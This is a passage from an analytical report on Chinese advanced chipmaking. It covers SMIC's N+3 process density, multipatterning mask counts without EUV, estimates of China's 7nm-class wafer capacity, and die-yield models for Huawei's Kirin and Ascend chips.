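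### The dispute over "5nm"

SMIC had published no roadmap that included a 5nm process, so the label came from analysts and the press. In September 2023, Patel and colleagues forecast that N+3 would be a true 5nm process with more than 130 million transistors per square millimetre, and that chips would follow in 2025 or 2026. TrendForce's *SMIC Reportedly to Manufacture 5nm Chips for Huawei Without EUV Machinery* (2024) reported rumours that production would start that year. In 2025, reports from China described the Kirin X90 in a new Huawei laptop as a 5nm chip. According to LaPedus's *Can China Make 5nm Chips?*, TechInsights examined the chip and found that it was made with the older N+2 process.

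The Kirin 9030 was the first chip that TechInsights confirmed was made with SMIC's N+3 process. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (December 2025) described the process as a scaled evolution of SMIC's 7nm-class technology, but "significantly less scaled" than the 5nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. From these findings, the German site heise online reported in *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* that N+3 approaches 5nm, while Tom's Hardware placed it between 7nm and 5nm and did not consider it a real generational leap. Ahmad and Wagner call it third-generation 7nm.

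N+3's density fits the 7nm-class label better than the 5nm-class one. N+3 is 5 per cent denser than TSMC's N6 but 18 per cent less dense than TSMC's N5, which Ahmad and Wagner rate at about 138 million transistors per square millimetre. The 2023 forecast was right about the date of N+3 but overestimated its density.

Huawei's density figures are higher because it counts differently. IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026) cites a paper by He Tingbo, the head of Huawei's chip business, that gives the Kirin 9030 Pro about 155 million transistors per square millimetre, 37 per cent above the Bohr figure for the same process. One possible reason is that Huawei includes SRAM, which packs transistors more tightly than logic. Ahmad and Wagner estimate the smallest SRAM cell at 0.026 square micrometres, which at six transistors per cell is about 230 million transistors per square millimetre.

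He's paper gives 238 million for the newer Kirin 9050 Pro, but that chip stacks two dies and Huawei counts the transistors in both over the same area. The individual dies are no more advanced than before. According to Bùi's *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, the compute die still uses N+3 and the other uses N+2, although neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed this.

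The finest pitch on a chip is also a poor guide to its class. N+3 has an M0 pitch of 32.5nm, finer than the 36nm Intel uses in its Panther Lake processors, which are made on the much newer 18A process. Yet N+3 is 38 per cent less dense than the densest version of 18A. Intel's process can go down to 32nm, but has less need to because it delivers power from the back of the wafer, which leaves more room for wires on the front.

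### Masks with and without EUV

Each exposure uses its own mask, so the mask count is also the number of times a wafer must go through a scanner. Patel and colleagues estimate that SMIC's 7nm process has more than 60 lithography steps, about 40 of them critical. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* reconstructs the complete mask set for N+3, but only paying subscribers can see the details, and the public estimates cover only some layers.

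A contributor to the SemiWiki forum estimates that N+3 takes four or five exposures for M0, four for M1, and three each for M2 and M3, for a total of 14 or 15. The same contributor counts 14 for N+2, so N+3 may have added one exposure or none in these layers. However, M0 gained a second round of spacers, which requires extra deposition and etching. The estimate is an informed guess from images of the chip, and it treats M1 as quadruple-patterned, where Ahmad and Wagner see double patterning.

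TSMC's 5nm process is the clearest example of how EUV reduces the number of masks. According to a conference report from the design-software company Cadence, the process has more than ten EUV layers, each of which replaces at least four masks. Ten or so EUV exposures therefore replace at least 40 masks, and TSMC's total mask count fell from one generation to the next for the first time. TSMC also tried making a 5nm-class M0 with immersion scanners alone. The SemiWiki contributor reports that this took five masks and left badly shaped breaks between the wires.

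In *CSTIC 2023*, Chen describes a Shanghai group's study of what an entire 5nm process would need without EUV. At the assumed metal pitch of about 30nm and gate pitch of about 50nm, some layers needed up to six masks. Chen estimates that the multipatterned layers alone would need around 80 masks.

These counts overstate EUV's advantage in one respect, because an immersion exposure costs less than an EUV exposure. Chen argues on SemiWiki that two immersion exposures cost much less than one EUV exposure and use half the energy, and that even four use slightly less energy. He also thinks that EUV needs a separate cut mask at a pitch of 40nm and double exposure for half-pitches below about 17nm. That view of EUV is more pessimistic than TSMC's mask counts suggest, and those counts describe a process that TSMC took into mass production.

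### Why extra exposures demand better overlay

SADP and SAQP set the distance between neighbouring lines without a second exposure, but every cut mask still has to line up with the lines it cuts. If wires and the gaps between them are equally wide, a cut that is one pitch wide and centred on a wire ends halfway across the gap on either side. It can be off by a quarter of the pitch before it damages the next wire or fails to cut the intended one. That margin is 10nm at a pitch of 40nm and 8nm at 32.5nm, and it has to cover errors in the size of the cut and the position of the wire as well as the overlay error.

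Small cuts also print poorly. A short rectangle on the mask comes out as an ellipse on the wafer, which can leave sharp horns at the end of a wire, or a slanted edge if the cut is misplaced. The SemiWiki contributor expects this to be a problem for M0 in N+3.

Fabs can widen the margin by forming alternate wires from different materials, so that an etch removes one kind and leaves the other. A cut can then overlap the neighbouring wires without damaging them. In the same example, the cut could be two pitches wide, which would triple the margin at 32.5nm to 24nm. A SiCarrier patent uses this method to make a 28nm-pitch layer with only three exposures, though the contributor thinks real designs would need a fourth. The method requires still more deposition and very selective etching.

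Alignment errors also build up across exposures. An older article from the industry association SEMI gives an overlay specification of about 2.5nm for advanced logic and DRAM. If a fab aligns two masks separately to the same earlier layer, and their errors are independent, the typical error between the two masks is about 1.4 times that of either one. Keeping that error within 2.5nm requires each exposure to be accurate to about 1.8nm. If the fab instead aligns each new layer to the one before it, keeping the accumulated error within 2.5nm after three steps requires about 1.4nm per step, which is tighter than the 1.5 to 2.4nm range of NXT:1980i-class tools. Fabs measure and correct some of the error, so these figures illustrate the trend and do not set a hard limit.

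The 1.5 to 2.4nm range also applies only to a single chuck. Cadence noted in another conference report that overlay is usually much better on one machine than across two, but that high-volume fabs cannot rely on a single machine. SEMI warned that fabs combining EUV and immersion scanners could lose 60 to 100 per cent of their overlay allowance to differences between machines. A Chinese fab without EUV avoids that mismatch, but it has many more immersion exposures to divide among its scanners.

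SMIC probably has enough accurate scanners for the hardest layers of N+3. The SemiWiki contributor thinks only a few layers need them and counts at least five NXT:2000i and four NXT:2050i machines at the company, but doesn't know how many are running. The contributor thinks spacer control is more likely than the scanners to explain N+3's poor yields.

### What N+4 and N+5 would have to shrink

SMIC has not announced the dimensions of its next processes. Ahmad and Wagner worked out a plausible path based on where N+3 could still improve. Their density figures follow directly from the size of the standard cell.

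| Process | Gate pitch | Cell height | Million transistors per mm² | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N+2 | 63 nm | 252 nm | about 93 | Scaled from N+3 |
| N+3 | 57 nm | 228 nm | 113.4 | Teardown |
| N+4 | 54 nm | 198 nm | 137.8 | Projection |
| N+5 | 53 nm | 170 nm | 163.6 | Projection |

N+4 would match the density of TSMC's N5. Most of the gain over N+3 would come from shorter cells, with room for four M0 wires between the power lines at the top and bottom instead of five. The two kinds of transistor in each cell would also have to sit closer together, as they do in Intel 4 and TSMC's N3 family.

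These changes make the next layers of wiring harder to print. About 5.7 M2 wires fit across the height of an N+3 cell, and keeping that number in a 198nm cell requires a pitch of about 35nm. SADP would then need a printed pitch of 70nm, which is below the scanner's limit, so M2 would have to move to SAQP. The shorter gate pitch has the same effect on M1. With three M1 wires for every two gates, the M1 pitch falls from 38nm to 36nm, and SADP would need a printed pitch of 72nm, also below the limit. SMIC could return to one M1 wire per gate and widen the pitch to 54nm, but cells with fewer M0 wires depend more on M1.

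The steps depend on one another, so their difficulties add up. Ahmad and Wagner think each change is plausible on its own, but with all of them combined, they expect N+4 to be harder than N+3, take longer and leave less margin for error. SAQP wiring layers could increase from one to three, each with its own cut masks and tighter overlay. The SemiWiki contributor guesses that an immersion-only N+4 will be ready in 2027 or 2028 and reach products a year later.

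Line pitch is unlikely to be what stops SMIC. In a patent application filed in October 2024, SMIC aims for a 24nm pitch in the densest parts of a chip, according to Chen. SAQP would need a printed pitch of only 96nm to reach that, which is easy for an immersion scanner. The design uses up to five masks for the layer and combines the dense areas with looser ones patterned by LELE, so it gives up some density for flexibility. SMIC has also been slow to shrink dimensions that its scanners could print smaller. Intel reached a gate pitch of 54nm with the same class of immersion scanner, while SMIC's N+3 is still at 57nm.

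N+5 would need a different approach, because the gate pitch could shrink little further. Even with EUV, about 48nm has been the practical minimum. Ahmad and Wagner suggest moving the power wiring and some transistor contacts to the back of the wafer. This would free space on the front, so the M0 and M2 pitches could widen, M0 to about 34nm, while the cell height fell to 170nm. SMIC would have to thin the wafer, expose the contacts from behind and align new wiring to transistors on the other side. The result would be about as dense as the high-performance version of Intel's 18A, but Ahmad and Wagner expect it to cost much more to make.

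## How many advanced logic wafers China can make each month

Estimates of how many 7nm-class wafers China could make each month at the start of 2026 range from fewer than 20,000 to about 50,000. Analysts disagree partly because they count different things. China's immersion scanners could in theory print more than a million wafers a month, far above all of these estimates, but most of the scanners make other kinds of chips, and a production line also needs many other tools.

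### What counts as capacity

Installed capacity is the number of wafers a fab could start each month with the tools it has running. Output is the number it makes, which is lower when orders are low or when engineers are still tuning a new line. A target is what a company or government hopes to reach. News reports often mix up the three.

Figures for "advanced" capacity also differ in what they count. China's AI processors need 7nm-class lines, but some totals appear to include everything from 28nm down. Some figures cover only SMIC and others the whole country, though this made little difference for 7nm capacity up to early 2026, because SMIC was still the only Chinese company known to make 7nm chips.

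SMIC's published capacity also needs converting, because the company reports it in 8-inch equivalents. It reported 1,116,800 wafers a month for the third quarter of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *中芯国际三季度收入毛利率超指引，净利润环比下降10.6%* (2026). A 300-millimetre (12-inch) wafer has 2.25 times the area of an 8-inch one, so this equals about 496,000 wafers at the 300-millimetre size used in this report. That total covers all of SMIC's processes, most of them much older than 7nm.

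The date of a capacity figure also matters. If a fab's capacity grows steadily from 45,000 wafers a month one December to 60,000 the next, it averages about 52,500 over the year, so multiplying the final figure by twelve would overstate the year's production by 14 per cent.

### What the scanners could print

The number of scanners sets an upper limit on wafer output. For one scanner, the limit is

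wafers per month = rated wafers per hour × hours in the month × share of time in productive use ÷ immersion exposures per wafer

A machine rated at 275 wafers an hour makes 275 exposures an hour, and a 7nm-class wafer needs dozens of them.

The American Enterprise Institute puts the throughput of 1980i-class scanners at 275 to 330 wafers an hour. SemiAnalysis estimated in 2023 that SMIC's 7nm process has more than 60 lithography steps, about 40 of them critical. The calculation below assumes that immersion scanners do the critical steps and older machines do the rest. It also assumes that the scanners are in productive use for 75 per cent of the 720 hours in a 30-day month, which allows for maintenance, set-up, test wafers and waiting.

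At the lower speed, one scanner can make 148,500 exposures a month (275 × 720 × 0.75), enough for about 3,700 wafers at 40 exposures each. At the higher speed, it can process about 4,500 wafers. If immersion scanners had to do all 60 steps, each could process about 2,500 wafers a month at the lower speed.

China has received roughly 285 to 315 immersion scanners since 2021, nearly all of which could probably print 7nm-class layers. The table shows one scanner's output at the lower speed multiplied by that range.

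| Process | Immersion exposures per wafer | Wafers per month, one scanner | Wafers per month, all 285–315 scanners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7nm-class | 40 | 3,700 | 1.06–1.17 million |
| 5nm-class, low estimate | 43 | 3,450 | 0.98–1.09 million |
| 5nm-class, high estimate | 80 | 1,860 | 530,000–585,000 |

These totals are upper limits that account only for lithography. For comparison, TSMC processes about 1.3 million wafers a month across old and new nodes, according to heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*.

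### The throughput cost of 5nm-class chips

The two 5nm-class rows differ so much because nobody outside SMIC knows how it would make such a chip. The high estimate comes from Chen's account of a Shanghai study, in which the multipatterned layers of an immersion-only 5nm process needed around 80 masks. Single-exposure layers would require more masks on top of those. On these numbers, moving from 7nm to 5nm class would at least halve the number of wafers each scanner could process.

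The low estimate starts from SMIC's existing process. Its projected N+4 would have to move two more wiring layers, M1 and M2, to quadruple patterning. Chen gives a maximum of five masks for such a layer. At five masks each, the two layers would need about three more exposures in total than the SemiWiki contributor counts for them in N+3, which would cut scanner output by 7 per cent. This estimate leaves out any extra masks for vias, so the true reduction is probably larger.

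A denser process also fits more circuits on each wafer, which helps make up for the lost wafers. N+4's projected density is 21.5 per cent above N+3's. Starting from 40 exposures per wafer, SMIC could therefore go up to about 48 before its scanners produced fewer transistors in total. At 80 exposures they would produce 39 per cent fewer, before any loss of yield.

The step from N+2 to N+3 added much less scanner time, since it probably required at most one more exposure in the finest wiring layers, but it still made circuits noticeably smaller. Ahmad and Wagner found that one type of processor core, whose design barely changed between Huawei's Kirin 9020 and Kirin 9030, shrank by about 22 per cent, mostly because of the new process.

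### Why real capacity is far below the ceiling

SMIC's advanced wafer capacity is far below what its scanners could support. By 2023, SemiAnalysis had heard that the company owned well over 30 advanced immersion scanners. At 3,700 7nm-class wafers a month each, 30 scanners could support about 111,000. That is more than twice the highest estimate of SMIC's 7nm-class capacity at the end of 2025, and SMIC had probably bought more scanners by then.

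Most of China's installed chipmaking tools are used to make memory and older logic chips. Converting a 28nm line to 7nm would reduce the supply of 28nm chips that Chinese carmakers and electronics companies buy.

Early in 2026, SMIC's co-chief executive, Zhao Haijun, told analysts that some of the equipment the company had bought might not form production lines that year, because it had bought some key equipment in advance and might not yet have the supporting equipment. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* assumes that the idle equipment includes advanced tools, though Zhao did not identify it.

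Even scanners that are running rarely reach the ideal rate. The slowest group of tools limits a line's output, and that group may be the etch or deposition tools. Engineers also use scanner time to develop new processes, and wafers with a badly aligned pattern have to go through the scanner again. To keep overlay errors small, a fab may use the same scanner for several layers of a wafer, even when another scanner is free.

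For these reasons, the figure of 3,700 wafers per scanner is more useful for testing other forecasts than for making one. Producing 60,000 wafers a month would take about 16 scanners at the ideal rate, or 32 at half that rate, and China clearly has that many. The number of scanners therefore does not rule out any of the published estimates of current capacity. Moving scanners from other work could raise capacity considerably if the other tools were available.

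### The published estimates and targets

The most detailed public estimate is from SemiAnalysis. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., September 2025) projects that SMIC will have capacity for 45,000 wafers a month at 7nm and below by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Patel and colleagues call the estimate conservative, and it leaves out the fabs that Huawei is building for itself.

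A few weeks earlier, sources had told the Financial Times that SMIC planned to double its 7nm capacity in 2026, according to TrendForce's *SMIC 1H25 Net Profit Rises 35.6%* (2025). The SemiAnalysis forecast implies growth of only a third that year.

Nikkei's sources gave a much lower starting point and a much higher goal. According to TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), China was making fewer than 20,000 wafers a month at 7nm- and 5nm-class levels in February 2026 and wanted to reach 100,000 within one to two years. Some of the sources said Beijing wanted to add another 500,000 by 2030. If that is on top of the 100,000, the total is 600,000, although the Tom's Hardware headline gives half a million. Nikkei also reported doubts that production could grow that much under American export controls.

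Based on conversations in the industry, the investment bank UBS put the combined "capacity expansion" of several advanced fabs at 30,000 to 50,000 wafers a month in 2025 and 50,000 to 60,000 or more in 2026. It had also heard of a target of 150,000 to 160,000 by the end of 2027. Tom's Hardware treats the 2025 figure as China's existing capacity at 28nm and below, but "capacity expansion" suggests capacity added during the year. That reading also fits the target better. If the figures are additions, they come to 80,000 to 110,000 over two years, and reaching the target would take at most 80,000 more in 2027, compared with at least 90,000 if they are total capacity.

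Goldman Sachs published the longest-range forecast in August 2026. It expects China's supply of wafers at 7nm and below to grow by 46 per cent a year from 2025 and reach 410,000 a month in 2035, according to Observatorio Global UDLAP's *China's advanced chip supply to surge by 2035 despite equipment bottlenecks*. 财新网's *高盛：未来10年中国先进制程芯片供需缺口缩至34%* (2026) reports that demand would grow by 17 per cent a year to 619,000 a month, mainly because of AI servers. The shortage would shrink from 92 per cent of demand to 34 per cent.

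| Forecaster and date | Quantity | Wafers per month | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Times, August 2025 | SMIC's 7nm capacity | Double in 2026 | Unnamed sources |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | SMIC's capacity at 7nm and below | 45,000 at end of 2025; 60,000 in 2026; 80,000 in 2027 | Analysts' model |
| Nikkei, February 2026 | China's output at 7nm and 5nm class | Under 20,000 in early 2026; goal of 100,000 in one to two years and another 500,000 by 2030 | Unnamed sources |
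| UBS, early 2026 | Probably additions at "advanced" fabs, perhaps including 28nm | 30,000–50,000 in 2025; 50,000–60,000 or more in 2026 | Industry discussions |
| Goldman Sachs, August 2026 | China's supply at 7nm and below | About 9,000–10,000 in 2025 (implied); 410,000 in 2035 | Supply and demand model |

Goldman's figure for 2025 can be calculated from its growth rates. Supply that grows 46 per cent a year for ten years increases 44-fold, so a supply of 410,000 wafers a month in 2035 implies about 9,300 in 2025. The demand forecast implies demand of about 129,000 wafers a month in 2025, and a 92 per cent shortage would leave a similar supply of about 10,300.

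### Why estimates of current capacity disagree

Goldman's implied figure of 10,000 wafers and the SemiAnalysis model's 45,000 are for the same year and nominally the same class of chip. Yield may explain the difference. Goldman assumes that SMIC's advanced lines will have a yield of 23 per cent in 2026, and 23 per cent of 45,000 is about 10,000. The two estimates therefore agree if Goldman's figure is the equivalent number of wafers on which every chip works.

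Goldman's forecast for 2035 gives some reason to doubt that it adjusts for yield. It assumes a yield of 75 per cent that year, so producing 410,000 fully working wafers would require starting about 547,000. It expects SMIC to add 30,000 to 50,000 wafers of monthly capacity a year through 2031 and 20,000 a year after that, a total increase of 260,000 to 380,000. Other companies would have to supply at least 120,000 more, which is a lot for a forecast that depends mainly on SMIC. If Goldman does not adjust for yield, its figure for 2025 supports Nikkei's sources.

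Nikkei's figure is for output and SemiAnalysis's is for capacity, so idle lines could in principle explain the difference. SMIC's accounts make this unlikely, at least for late 2026. The company used 97.3 per cent of its capacity in the third quarter, leaving about 13,000 12-inch wafer equivalents a month idle across all its processes. If it had capacity for 50,000 7nm-class wafers a month, it must have used at least 37,000 of that. This assumes that SMIC includes its advanced lines in the total and counts them only after they are running normally. The evidence is weaker for the second quarter, when utilisation was 93.7 per cent and about 31,000 equivalents a month were idle.

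More likely, the two sources disagree about how many 7nm lines were running. SMIC might have installed enough tools for 45,000 wafers but still have been starting up some lines when Nikkei's sources gave their figure. Those sources may also have had old information or known about only some of the fabs. Tom's Hardware notes that SMIC has spread its advanced production across Shanghai, Shenzhen and Beijing, which makes it harder for any one person to know the total.

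In *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, Liang and Li (July 2026) described SMIC's limited capacity as a more immediate constraint on replacing Nvidia than Chinese design skills. But this shortage does not show which capacity estimate is right. If Goldman is right about demand, even 50,000 wafers a month would have met less than half of it in 2025.

The SemiAnalysis estimate is better defined than Nikkei's because it is for a specific company, process class and date. Nikkei's sources may have had direct knowledge, but readers cannot check what they counted. A range of 20,000 to 50,000 wafers a month is reasonable for early 2026, though the upper end is more likely to be installed capacity than steady output.

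### What SMIC's results show

SMIC does not publish its 7nm capacity. Its results break down revenue by product type, wafer size and region, but not by process. The results still help test the forecasts, because they constrain estimates of how fast the company as a whole can grow.

SMIC expected to add about 40,000 12-inch-equivalent wafers of monthly capacity during 2026, across all its processes. The SemiAnalysis forecast of growth from 45,000 to 60,000 would use more than a third of that increase. Goldman's assumption of 30,000 to 50,000 new advanced wafers a year would use at least three quarters of it, and the high end of that range would exceed it. The Financial Times report would imply doubling 7nm capacity from the SemiAnalysis baseline of 45,000, which would also exceed the whole planned increase.

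SMIC could raise its 7nm capacity faster by converting existing lines, which wouldn't change its total capacity much. Still, Tom's Hardware expects much of the new capacity to be for older processes. In the third quarter, SMIC's monthly capacity rose by 20,300 8-inch equivalents, or about 9,000 12-inch wafers, which is close to the pace needed to add 40,000 a year.

Zhao said that demand for AI-related chips had grown faster than SMIC expected, according to Ma (2026) in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*. The examples were controllers, specialty memory and BCD chips, which manage electrical power. These chips, which data centres need around their processors, are not AI accelerators. The stockbrokers' analysts 付 and 王 (2026) report in *中芯国际(688981)2026年三季度业绩点评* that SMIC has been moving capacity from phone and consumer chips to these products.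 The shift helps to explain SMIC's higher revenue but does not mean that it is making more 7nm wafers.

SMIC has raised its prices as its fabs have filled up. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC told customers to expect "fairer pricing" after the second quarter. The company's management expects supply to stay tight in 2027.

### Hua Hong's entry into 7nm

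Hua Hong is set to become the second Chinese company to make 7nm chips. *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive* (Dawn, 2026) cites four people who told Reuters that Huali, Hua Hong's contract chipmaking unit, was preparing a 7nm process at Fab 6 in Shanghai. Huali planned to be able to make a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026 and to expand later. The Chinese chip designer Biren was already using the line to prepare a prototype.

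A few thousand wafers would equal perhaps a tenth of SMIC's capacity, but the choice of fab matters more than the initial volume. Huali's Fab 6 makes 22nm and 28nm chips, so it probably already has immersion scanners and many of the other tools that a 7nm process needs. If Huali can get 7nm working there, other 28nm fabs could try the same conversion.

The origin of the process is unclear. Huawei worked with Huali on it, and the Huawei-backed toolmaker SiCarrier was among the domestic equipment suppliers that supported the work. Reuters could not find out which companies supplied the main equipment or how efficient the line was. heise thinks it plausible that Hua Hong adopted SMIC's 7nm process. SMIC could have licensed it or shared it through Huawei, but neither company has announced such an arrangement. Copying a working process would save a new producer years of development, although its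 engineers would still have to adapt each step to their own tools.

Hua Hong has also been bringing Huali under its listed company. When the listed company announced the takeover in December 2025, it also planned to raise 7.56 billion yuan (about $1.1 billion) for upgrades and research at Huali. By September 2026 it had issued the shares to buy 97.5 per cent of Huali, according to Chen (2026), *Hua Hong Grace completes Huali Micoelectronics acquisition, state parent raises stake*. The planned 7.56 billion yuan is modest for a foundry that wants to expand at 7nm, so Huali would probably need more money to grow beyond the first few thousand wafers.

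### The Huawei-linked fabs

Fabs linked to Huawei could add more capacity than Hua Hong, but there is less evidence about when. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that one fab dedicated to Huawei's AI chips would start production by the end of that year and two more would follow in 2026. Once fully running, the three could together make more than SMIC's comparable lines were making at the time.

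Patel and colleagues believe that Huawei owns and operates these fabs. They say that SiCarrier has raised $2.8 billion, which is going into fabs staffed by Huawei employees, and that Huawei has bought more than $9 billion of tools to use and to copy. They also say that Huawei and SMIC are working together on process technology. They suggest that the fabs' combined production could exceed SMIC's as early as 2026, which goes further than the newspaper's account of the fabs' potential.

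That timetable looks too optimistic. In March 2026 Reuters still described SMIC as the only Chinese company able to make 7nm chips, although the first Huawei fab should have started by then. The fab may have been late, running in secret, or making only test wafers. According to TrendForce, PengXinWei (PXW) was serving as a base for Huawei's research and pilot lines. A pilot line tests whether a process works and usually makes few wafers for sale. Dongguan Guangmao Technologies was aiming to make chips more advanced than 10nm.

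If the three fabs reach full production, the national total will be far higher than the SemiAnalysis forecast for SMIC. Treating the fabs as planned capacity is safer until one of their chips appears in a teardown or a customer confirms deliveries.

### How many scanners the targets would take

Meeting the goal of 100,000 wafers a month would take about 27 scanners at the ideal rate for 7nm-class chips, or 54 at half that rate. China has enough scanners, so progress will depend more on the other tools and on engineers' ability to get new production lines running. The goal is also modest by world standards. TSMC expects to make that many wafers a month with its 2nm process alone, according to TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026).

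Reaching 600,000 wafers a month by 2030 would be much harder. For 7nm-class chips, it would take about 160 scanners running at the ideal rate, more than half of those delivered since 2021. At half the ideal rate, it would take about 320, slightly more than the total delivered in that period. 5nm-class chips, at 80 exposures per wafer, would require twice as many scanners in each case. To reach this target with its present scanners, China would have to take many of them away from DRAM and older logic.

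Making the 410,000 wafers Goldman forecasts for 2035 would take about 110 scanners at the ideal rate for 7nm-class chips, or 220 at half that rate. That forecast is for a larger stock of tools than China has now, since it allows another decade for buying more, including Chinese ones. Goldman expects the chip industry's capital spending in China to reach $82 billion in 2030, and domestic toolmakers' share of the Chinese market to rise from 26 per cent by value in 2025 to 38 per cent in 2028, according to 东方财富网's *高盛上调预测：2030年中国芯片业资本开支将达820亿美元* (2026). Goldman still regards lithography equipment as the main obstacle to self-sufficiency.

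## How many of the chips work, and what they cost in time and money

Many of the dies on SMIC's wafers do not work, and larger dies fail more often. At the defect rates analysts have suggested for SMIC, 70 to 83 per cent of dies the size of a phone processor would work, but only 12 to 33 per cent of dies near the maximum size would. By one estimate, turning a wafer into finished AI chips takes about eight months.

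### Line yield, die yield and packaging yield

Line yield is the share of wafers that reach the end of the process. Fabs scrap wafers that break, go through a step with the wrong settings or have a fault that engineers cannot undo. The extra steps of multipatterning take more time and also lower line yield, because the fab can lose wafers at each one. In a hypothetical fab that lost one wafer in 10,000 at every step, about 90 per cent would survive a process of 1,000 steps and 86 per cent a process of 1,500.

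Die yield is the share of dies on finished wafers that are usable. Some dies fail because a particle or a patterning fault has broken a circuit. Others work but are too slow or use too much power, which engineers call a parametric loss. A chip designer can reduce these losses by relaxing the speed and power limits, but the chips it sells will then vary more.

Packaging yield accounts for losses in assembly, and Epoch AI assumes it is 80 per cent for Huawei's Ascend 910C. The memory stacks that go into the package have their own yield losses.

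The three yields multiply. If 95 per cent of wafers survive, half the dies on them work and 80 per cent of packages work, 38 per cent of the original dies end up in working accelerators. Press reports often give a single figure for "yield" without specifying which losses it includes.

### A formula for die yield

The simplest formula for die yield is

yield = exp(−area × defect density)

where defect density is the average number of chip-killing defects per square centimetre. Multiplying it by the area gives the average number of defects on a die. If defects land independently of one another, the exponential is the chance that a die has none. Doubling the area squares the yield, so if half the dies of one size work, only a quarter will work at twice that size.

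| Die | Area | Yield at 0.14 defects per cm² | Yield at 0.26 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 phone processor | 137 mm² | 83% | 70% |
| One logic die of the Ascend 950 | about 400 mm² | 57% | 35% |
| One logic die of the Ascend 910C | about 665 mm² | 39% | 18% |
| A die near the maximum size | 800 mm² | 33% | 12% |

The die areas are fairly reliable, although those for the Ascend chips are approximate. The defect densities are much less reliable. The figure of 0.14 comes from a 12 September 2023 article by Patel and colleagues, who heard it from sources in China and introduced it with the word "allegedly". They put the defect density of TSMC's N5 and N6 processes at about half that.

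The figure of 0.26 defects per square centimetre comes from Epoch AI's assumption that 70 per cent of Kirin 9020 dies work, which it made to show how quickly yield falls with die size. Each die measures 1.37 square centimetres, so the implied defect density is −ln 0.7 ÷ 1.37.

Both figures are for chips made on SMIC's N+2 process. The Ascend 950 uses N+3, which is newer and has finer wires, so its defect density could be higher.

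### Other evidence about SMIC's yield

Estimates of the yield, or share of working chips, from SMIC's 7nm process in 2023 varied widely. A Nomura analyst put it at about 50 per cent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's Breakthrough 7nm Chips Projected at 50% Yield*. Other commentators said 10 per cent, which Patel and colleagues called nonsense. The best-known chip made on the process was the Kirin 9000S, a phone processor of about 107 square millimetres. At 0.14 defects per square centimetre, 86 per cent of those dies would work. A 50 per cent yield would imply 0.65 defects per square centimetre, more than four times as many.

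Patel and colleagues had some physical evidence for their view. The transistors and lowest wires looked clean and uniform in published images, and phones containing the chip varied little in performance, which suggested that Huawei had not relaxed its limits to use weak dies. They acknowledged that this evidence was inconclusive and that parametric yield was unknown. In an example with dies the size of Nvidia's H100, about 800 square millimetres, they used a yield of 50 per cent, although their own defect density would give about a third.

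In September 2025, Patel and colleagues described yields on SMIC's 7nm-class processes as poor. They blamed immature processes, export controls and the difficulty of making dies as large as the Ascend's. Yields could be poor even if SMIC's defect density had not risen, because at 0.14 defects per square centimetre, a process that yields well for phone processors yields badly for a 665-square-millimetre die.

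Morgan Stanley expected the yield on SMIC's AI chips to reach 30 per cent by the end of 2025, according to Wccftech's *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*, which relied on an excerpt from the bank's report that someone posted on social media. If that is the die yield for a 665-square-millimetre die, it implies a defect density of 0.18, or about 0.15 if the figure also includes packaging losses of 20 per cent. A range of 0.14 to 0.26 is therefore a reasonable working assumption for N+2, though none of these estimates comes from SMIC's own data.

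### Clustered defects and spare cores

The simple formula underestimates the yield of large dies because defects tend to cluster. When many defects fall on the same few dies, more of the others escape. A common correction is

yield = (1 + area × defect density ÷ α)^−α

where a smaller α means stronger clustering. With α at 2, and the defect density adjusted so that 70 per cent of the phone processors still work, the yield of an 800-square-millimetre die is 22 per cent instead of 12. For a 400-square-millimetre die, it rises from 35 to 41 per cent.

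Accelerators can also work with some of their circuits switched off. They contain many copies of the same processing core, so a designer can sell a die with a faulty core as a slightly slower product, or include spare cores. Nvidia sells the main version of the H100 with 132 of its 144 core blocks active.

Spare cores can raise the yield substantially. At 0.26 defects per square centimetre, about 35 per cent of 400-square-millimetre dies have no defects and 37 per cent have exactly one. If cores fill 70 per cent of the die and Huawei can switch off one faulty core, a further 26 per cent of dies become usable, which raises the yield to 61 per cent. Parametric losses would lower it again. The yields in the table are therefore more useful for comparing die sizes than for predicting how many Ascend dies Huawei can use.

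### Why the Ascend 950 has smaller dies

Huawei could use large dies in the 910C partly because TSMC made many of them. The 950 depends much more on SMIC, whose higher defect density makes large dies expensive. A 300-millimetre wafer holds about 80 large dies of 665 square millimetres, or about 140 smaller dies of 400 square millimetres. At 0.14 defects per square centimetre, a wafer yields enough working dies for about 16 accelerators with two large dies each, or about 40 with two smaller dies each. At 0.26 defects per square centimetre, those totals fall to about 7 and 25.

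The gain in computing power is smaller because each 950 has lower rated performance. Epoch AI's production totals for 2026 imply that a 910C is equivalent to about 0.8 of an H100 and a 950 to about half. At those ratios, a wafer of the smaller 950 dies supplies about 1.6 times as much computing power as a wafer of 910C dies at the lower defect density, and 2.2 times as much at the higher one. This assumes that both chips have the same defect density, although the 950 uses a newer process.

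Smaller dies help because Huawei can test them before packaging and pair up the ones that work. A wafer holds 140 dies of 400 square millimetres. At 0.26 defects per square centimetre, about 49 of them work, enough for about 25 accelerators. If each accelerator used a single 800-square-millimetre die, the wafer would yield 8. The gain depends on testing, because the chance that two untested 400-square-millimetre dies both work is 12 per cent, the same as for one die of 800.

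In March 2026, TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* argued that N+3 was good enough for a phone processor but not viable for data-centre AI chips. TechInsights expected the limits of DUV lithography and the newness of the process to cause low yields on dies much larger than a phone processor. It thought China might still develop the process out of national pride, even without commercial success.

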